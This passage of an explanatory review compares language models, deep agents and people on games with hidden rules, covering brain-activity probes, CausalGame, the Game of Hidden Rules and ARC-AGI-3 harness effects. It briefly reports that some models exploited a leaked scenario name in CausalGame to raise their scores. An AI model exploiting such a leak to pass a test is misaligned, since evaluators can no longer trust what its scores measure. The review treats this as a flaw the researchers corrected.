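The people in this study played inside a scanner, so Botos and colleagues could also compare the models' activations with brain activity. They gave seven of the eight language models the record of a person's game up to a given step, leaving out the largest Qwen model because running it themselves would have exceeded their budget. They saved each model's activations at the end of the text, before it wrote anything. Then they cleared the input and repeated this for the next step, so the model had no reasoning of its own to draw on.

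The method works like a linear probe whose target is a brain signal instead of a fact about the game. For each small region of the brain, the researchers fitted weights that predict the signal *y* at scan *t* from the model's activations *h* two to five scans earlier, because blood flow lags behind neural activity:

*ŷ*(*t*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *h*(*t* − *k*) + other terms, with *k* = 2, 3, 4, 5

The other terms cover the player's key presses, the game and level, and the time. The researchers credited a model only with the part of the prediction that came from its activations. They fitted the weights on two-thirds of each game's levels and tested them on the rest, using data from the 21 people in the second group.

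In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity reached about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models and stayed below 0.015 for the deep agents. The ratio between the two was similar elsewhere in the brain. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal, though nobody knows how much of the rest any model could predict. Researchers usually find this out by scanning several people as they see the same thing, but here no two people's games stayed the same for long. On one level, 14 of the 21 people had played a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step.

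Three controls help to show where the match comes from. Language models with random weights did worse than trained ones by a factor of 6.4 to 6.9, so the network's design alone does not explain the match. Shuffling the order of the activations within an attempt, a level or a game also reduced accuracy substantially, so the match follows the game from moment to moment. Changing the information given to the model made little difference, whether by cutting the history to a tenth of its length or by adding the true rules of the game to the prompt.

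Having the model read the rules or see a long stretch of play first did little to help it predict brain activity, though either would probably have helped if the match depended on learned rules. The similarity therefore seems to concern the current state of the game, meaning where things are and what has just happened. Botos and colleagues draw the same conclusion. But their extra terms didn't include the positions of the objects, so it's unclear how much a plain list of those positions would have predicted without a language model.

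The comparison with EMPA is uneven for a related reason. The researchers represented EMPA only by its current rules, leaving out the board and EMPA's plans. Those rules predicted brain activity slightly better than DDQN did in 19 of 23 regions. This agrees with the earlier study by Tomov and colleagues, but the DDQN in that study was a poor benchmark. Botos and colleagues found seven programming errors in it, including one that limited its random exploration to two of its six actions.

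A result by Paugam and colleagues (2025) suggests that agents trained only on the game in question often predict brain activity poorly. According to Botos and colleagues, networks trained from scratch on a video game in that study predicted players' brain activity unreliably, and untrained networks of the same design did almost as well. In *Reason to Play*, too, a language model with random weights did about as well as the trained deep agents. As with any probe, a low score doesn't show that such agents lack representations of objects or rules.

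### Does the written reasoning guide the moves?

A language model that plays this way leaves a written record of its guesses about the game, which other agents don't. In one game of Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 first had to work out which object it controlled. It pressed "up", saw the dark blue square move up, and wrote that it must be the dark blue square. After its first win, it wrote that the goal was probably to pick up the orange object and take it to the green one. Later it died after touching a gold object and wrote that gold seemed dangerous.

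If the model uses these statements to choose its moves, it has explicit knowledge in Davies's sense. But it could also write sensible rules and choose its moves some other way, as the models did when they described a short route and then took a long one.

Botos and colleagues tested how much the reasoning mattered by turning it off, so that the model's record contained only its observations and actions. DeepSeek V3.2 went from solving 65% of levels to 18%, and the largest Qwen model from 55% to 19%. The smallest Qwen model was an exception, solving 11% with reasoning and at least 13% without it.

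So the reasoning clearly affects how the stronger models play. But turning it off doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because this also removes route planning, arithmetic about positions and the extra computation that comes with writing. A more specific test would keep the reasoning on and change only what the record says about one rule. In the Zelda game, an experimenter could replace "gold is dangerous" with "gold is harmless" in the model's record, remove the line about its death, and see whether it walks into gold squares. This test works like editing the key network's flag, but doesn't require access to the activations.

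There is some evidence that written rules can guide play when they come from someone else. In Colas and colleagues' experiment, advice reduced risky moves and sped up important discoveries for people and for their agent, and it also worked when people and agents advised each other. The agent in that study treats a message *L* as evidence about the rules *T*, alongside its own experience *E*:

P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*)

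To estimate P(*L* | *T*), the agent uses a language model to predict how likely a player who believed *T* would be to write the message *L*. For example, a player who thinks yellow kills is more likely to write "Avoid yellow." The rules certainly guide this agent's moves, because its planner uses them to simulate the game. A language model playing on its own has no built-in connection between rules and moves.

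### Writing the rules of a recorded game

In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) gave two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, ten frames of recorded play from each of nine games and asked them to state each game's rules as a complete VGDL description. The models either wrote the description directly or first wrote a causal model of the game and translated that into VGDL.

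Four language models judged the two attempts against the true description. They chose the attempt based on a causal model between 52% and 81% of the time, with the highest rate when Qwen3-8B judged its own attempts.

These percentages measure which attempt was better, not whether either was right. The other scores measure how closely the text of an attempt matches the true description, but a close match can still get the rules wrong. If a description says that the door disappears when the avatar has no keys, instead of when it has at least one, nearly every word is correct but the rule is reversed. The highest similarity, 0.955, came when the researchers supplied the list of objects and the level layout and left out only the collision rules and the conditions for winning and losing. Jiwatode and colleagues acknowledge that current measures don't adequately capture causal induction.

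A game description written in VGDL can be played, which makes a better test possible. An experimenter could run the model's version beside the real game, make the same moves in both, and count how often the results differ. Moves that don't appear in the recording would matter most. Ten frames of someone else's play may not show what happens when an avatar without a key touches a door, and a model that can't choose its own actions can't test this.

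### Looking for a hidden cause

In *CausalGame*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a language model can choose its own experiments, but the evidence it gets is misleading. The model designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in ten batches to test its designs, then submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones. It also writes a report on why the design works.

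In one family of scenarios, the model receives damage data only for drones that return. A working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive more often. Suppose storms break the antennas of 50 out of 100 drones, and 80% of those 50 return, compared with 40% of the rest. The model's data would then include 40 drones with broken antennas and 20 with working ones. Protection that kept every antenna working would lower survival from 60% to 40%, even though the data seem to suggest that antennas need more protection.

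Chen and colleagues tested 30 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Choosing the protection at random gives 52%. When the models could see a balanced sample of drones instead of mainly survivors, their average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the misleading sample explains much of the shortfall.

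The reports were worse than the designs, so a good design, like a high game score, doesn't establish that the player knows why it works. Other language models, acting as judges, gave only 5% to 7% of attempts credit for causal reasoning. In a second family of scenarios, a hidden zone affects both a drone's altitude and its chance of failure. Only two attempts there reached the best survival range, and neither report identified the cause.

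Understanding helped where it appeared. Among attempts that had reached 75% to 85% survival in small batches, those with correct causal reasoning gained an average of 3 points in the final test, while the others lost 4.5. The designs themselves provide similar evidence that doesn't rely on judges. In about a tenth of the antenna attempts, the model tried a design with low antenna protection, the correct choice, but then submitted one with high protection.

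The study compares models with the best possible design, not with people, who also tend to be misled by this kind of sample. It also predates the models that now lead on unfamiliar games, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Chen and colleagues tested earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The game's software also leaked the name of the scenario, such as "deployment zone trap", and some models picked it up. On those attempts, their survival rate was on average 18.5 points higher than after the researchers fixed the leak. The main results exclude those attempts.

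### Which rules are hard, and for whom?

In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player sorts coloured shapes into four buckets by an unstated rule. The game suits comparisons between people and agents because both can play it on the same boards. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) explains that the experimenter chooses the rule and can control which pieces appear. The rule may stay the same or change during the game.

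In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of agent on 18 or more such rules. One kind received the board as a set of grids, one for each colour and shape, while the other received it as a list of objects, each with its colour, shape and position.

The format of the board changed which rules were hard for the agents. Agents given grids learned rules about position, such as "pieces in this quarter of the board go in that bucket", more easily than rules about colour or shape. Agents given lists learned colour and shape rules at least as easily as position rules. Both struggled most when pieces had to leave the board in a particular order of colours or shapes. So if people and an agent find different rules hard, the reason may be how the experimenter described the board to the agent, and a fair comparison would need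 to try more than one format.

The grid agents generalised poorly to new positions. During training, pieces appeared only on the white squares of a checkerboard. When pieces could appear anywhere, the share of wrong moves typically rose from 25–35% to 55–75%. For some rules about position it exceeded 80%, which is worse than the 75% expected from picking one of the four buckets at random. A person who had learned that pieces in one quarter of the grid go in a particular bucket would surely apply that rule to the black squares too.

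Mathew and colleagues gave the list agents a different test, with 16 pieces instead of nine. The agents did fairly well on rules about colour or shape and less well on rules about order. The two tests are too different to show which format generalises better, but the 16-piece test suggests that an agent that has learned a colour rule can apply it to a board with more pieces.

The researchers also examined *transfer*, or whether learning one rule helps with another. They divided the number of moves an agent needed after earlier training by the number it needed from scratch, so a ratio below 1 means the earlier training helped. One target rule required the player to remove pieces in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. List agents that had first learned each half of this rule separately needed about a fifth as many moves to learn the combined rule, a ratio of about 0.2. For grid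 agents, the ratio stayed near 1.

This looks like good evidence that list agents reuse parts of rules, but some unrelated rules also sped them up. The criterion for learning is also rather easy to meet. An agent counts as having learned a rule once it makes ten correct moves in a row, but one that is wrong 30% of the time, with independent mistakes, would do that by luck after about 115 moves on average.

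The 2026 study also includes human players, but it tests whether help from a bot changed how they played. It doesn't rank the rules by how hard people found them or measure whether learning the halves of a rule helps people as much as it helped the list agents.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known comparison between people and current models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, after testing that people could solve every game. AI systems did badly when it came out but now match or beat people.

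In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reported that ARC Prize later revised five of its launch figures, so the 96% may have changed. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%.

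A model's score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and its moves back. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the other, called a provider adapter, its full reasoning carries over from move to move, and the software condenses it when it gets too long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of December:

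| Model | Notes only | Reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin's title attributes the higher score to the harness. That seems to understate the model's contribution, because the adapter supplies only the model's own earlier reasoning, not rules or strategies. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter arguably matches how they play more closely than the standard harness does. The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions.

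The gap between the two columns shows that the models play worse when part of their record of a game is taken away. A model's weights are the same with either harness, so whatever it learns about a game during play has to be in that record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect in July for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the model could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

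According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example in which the model recorded the level, the direction a central hub was facing, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. This resembles EMPA's approach more than DDQN's, although, unlike EMPA, the model was not given a language for the rules.

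Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. Perfect scores on these games don't show how robust it is, because a player can succeed without giving up a rule that used to be true. The games in *Reason to Play* have the same limitation because their later levels add rules but never contradict old ones. Botos and colleagues recommend that future games include objects that are safe on one level and deadly on the next.
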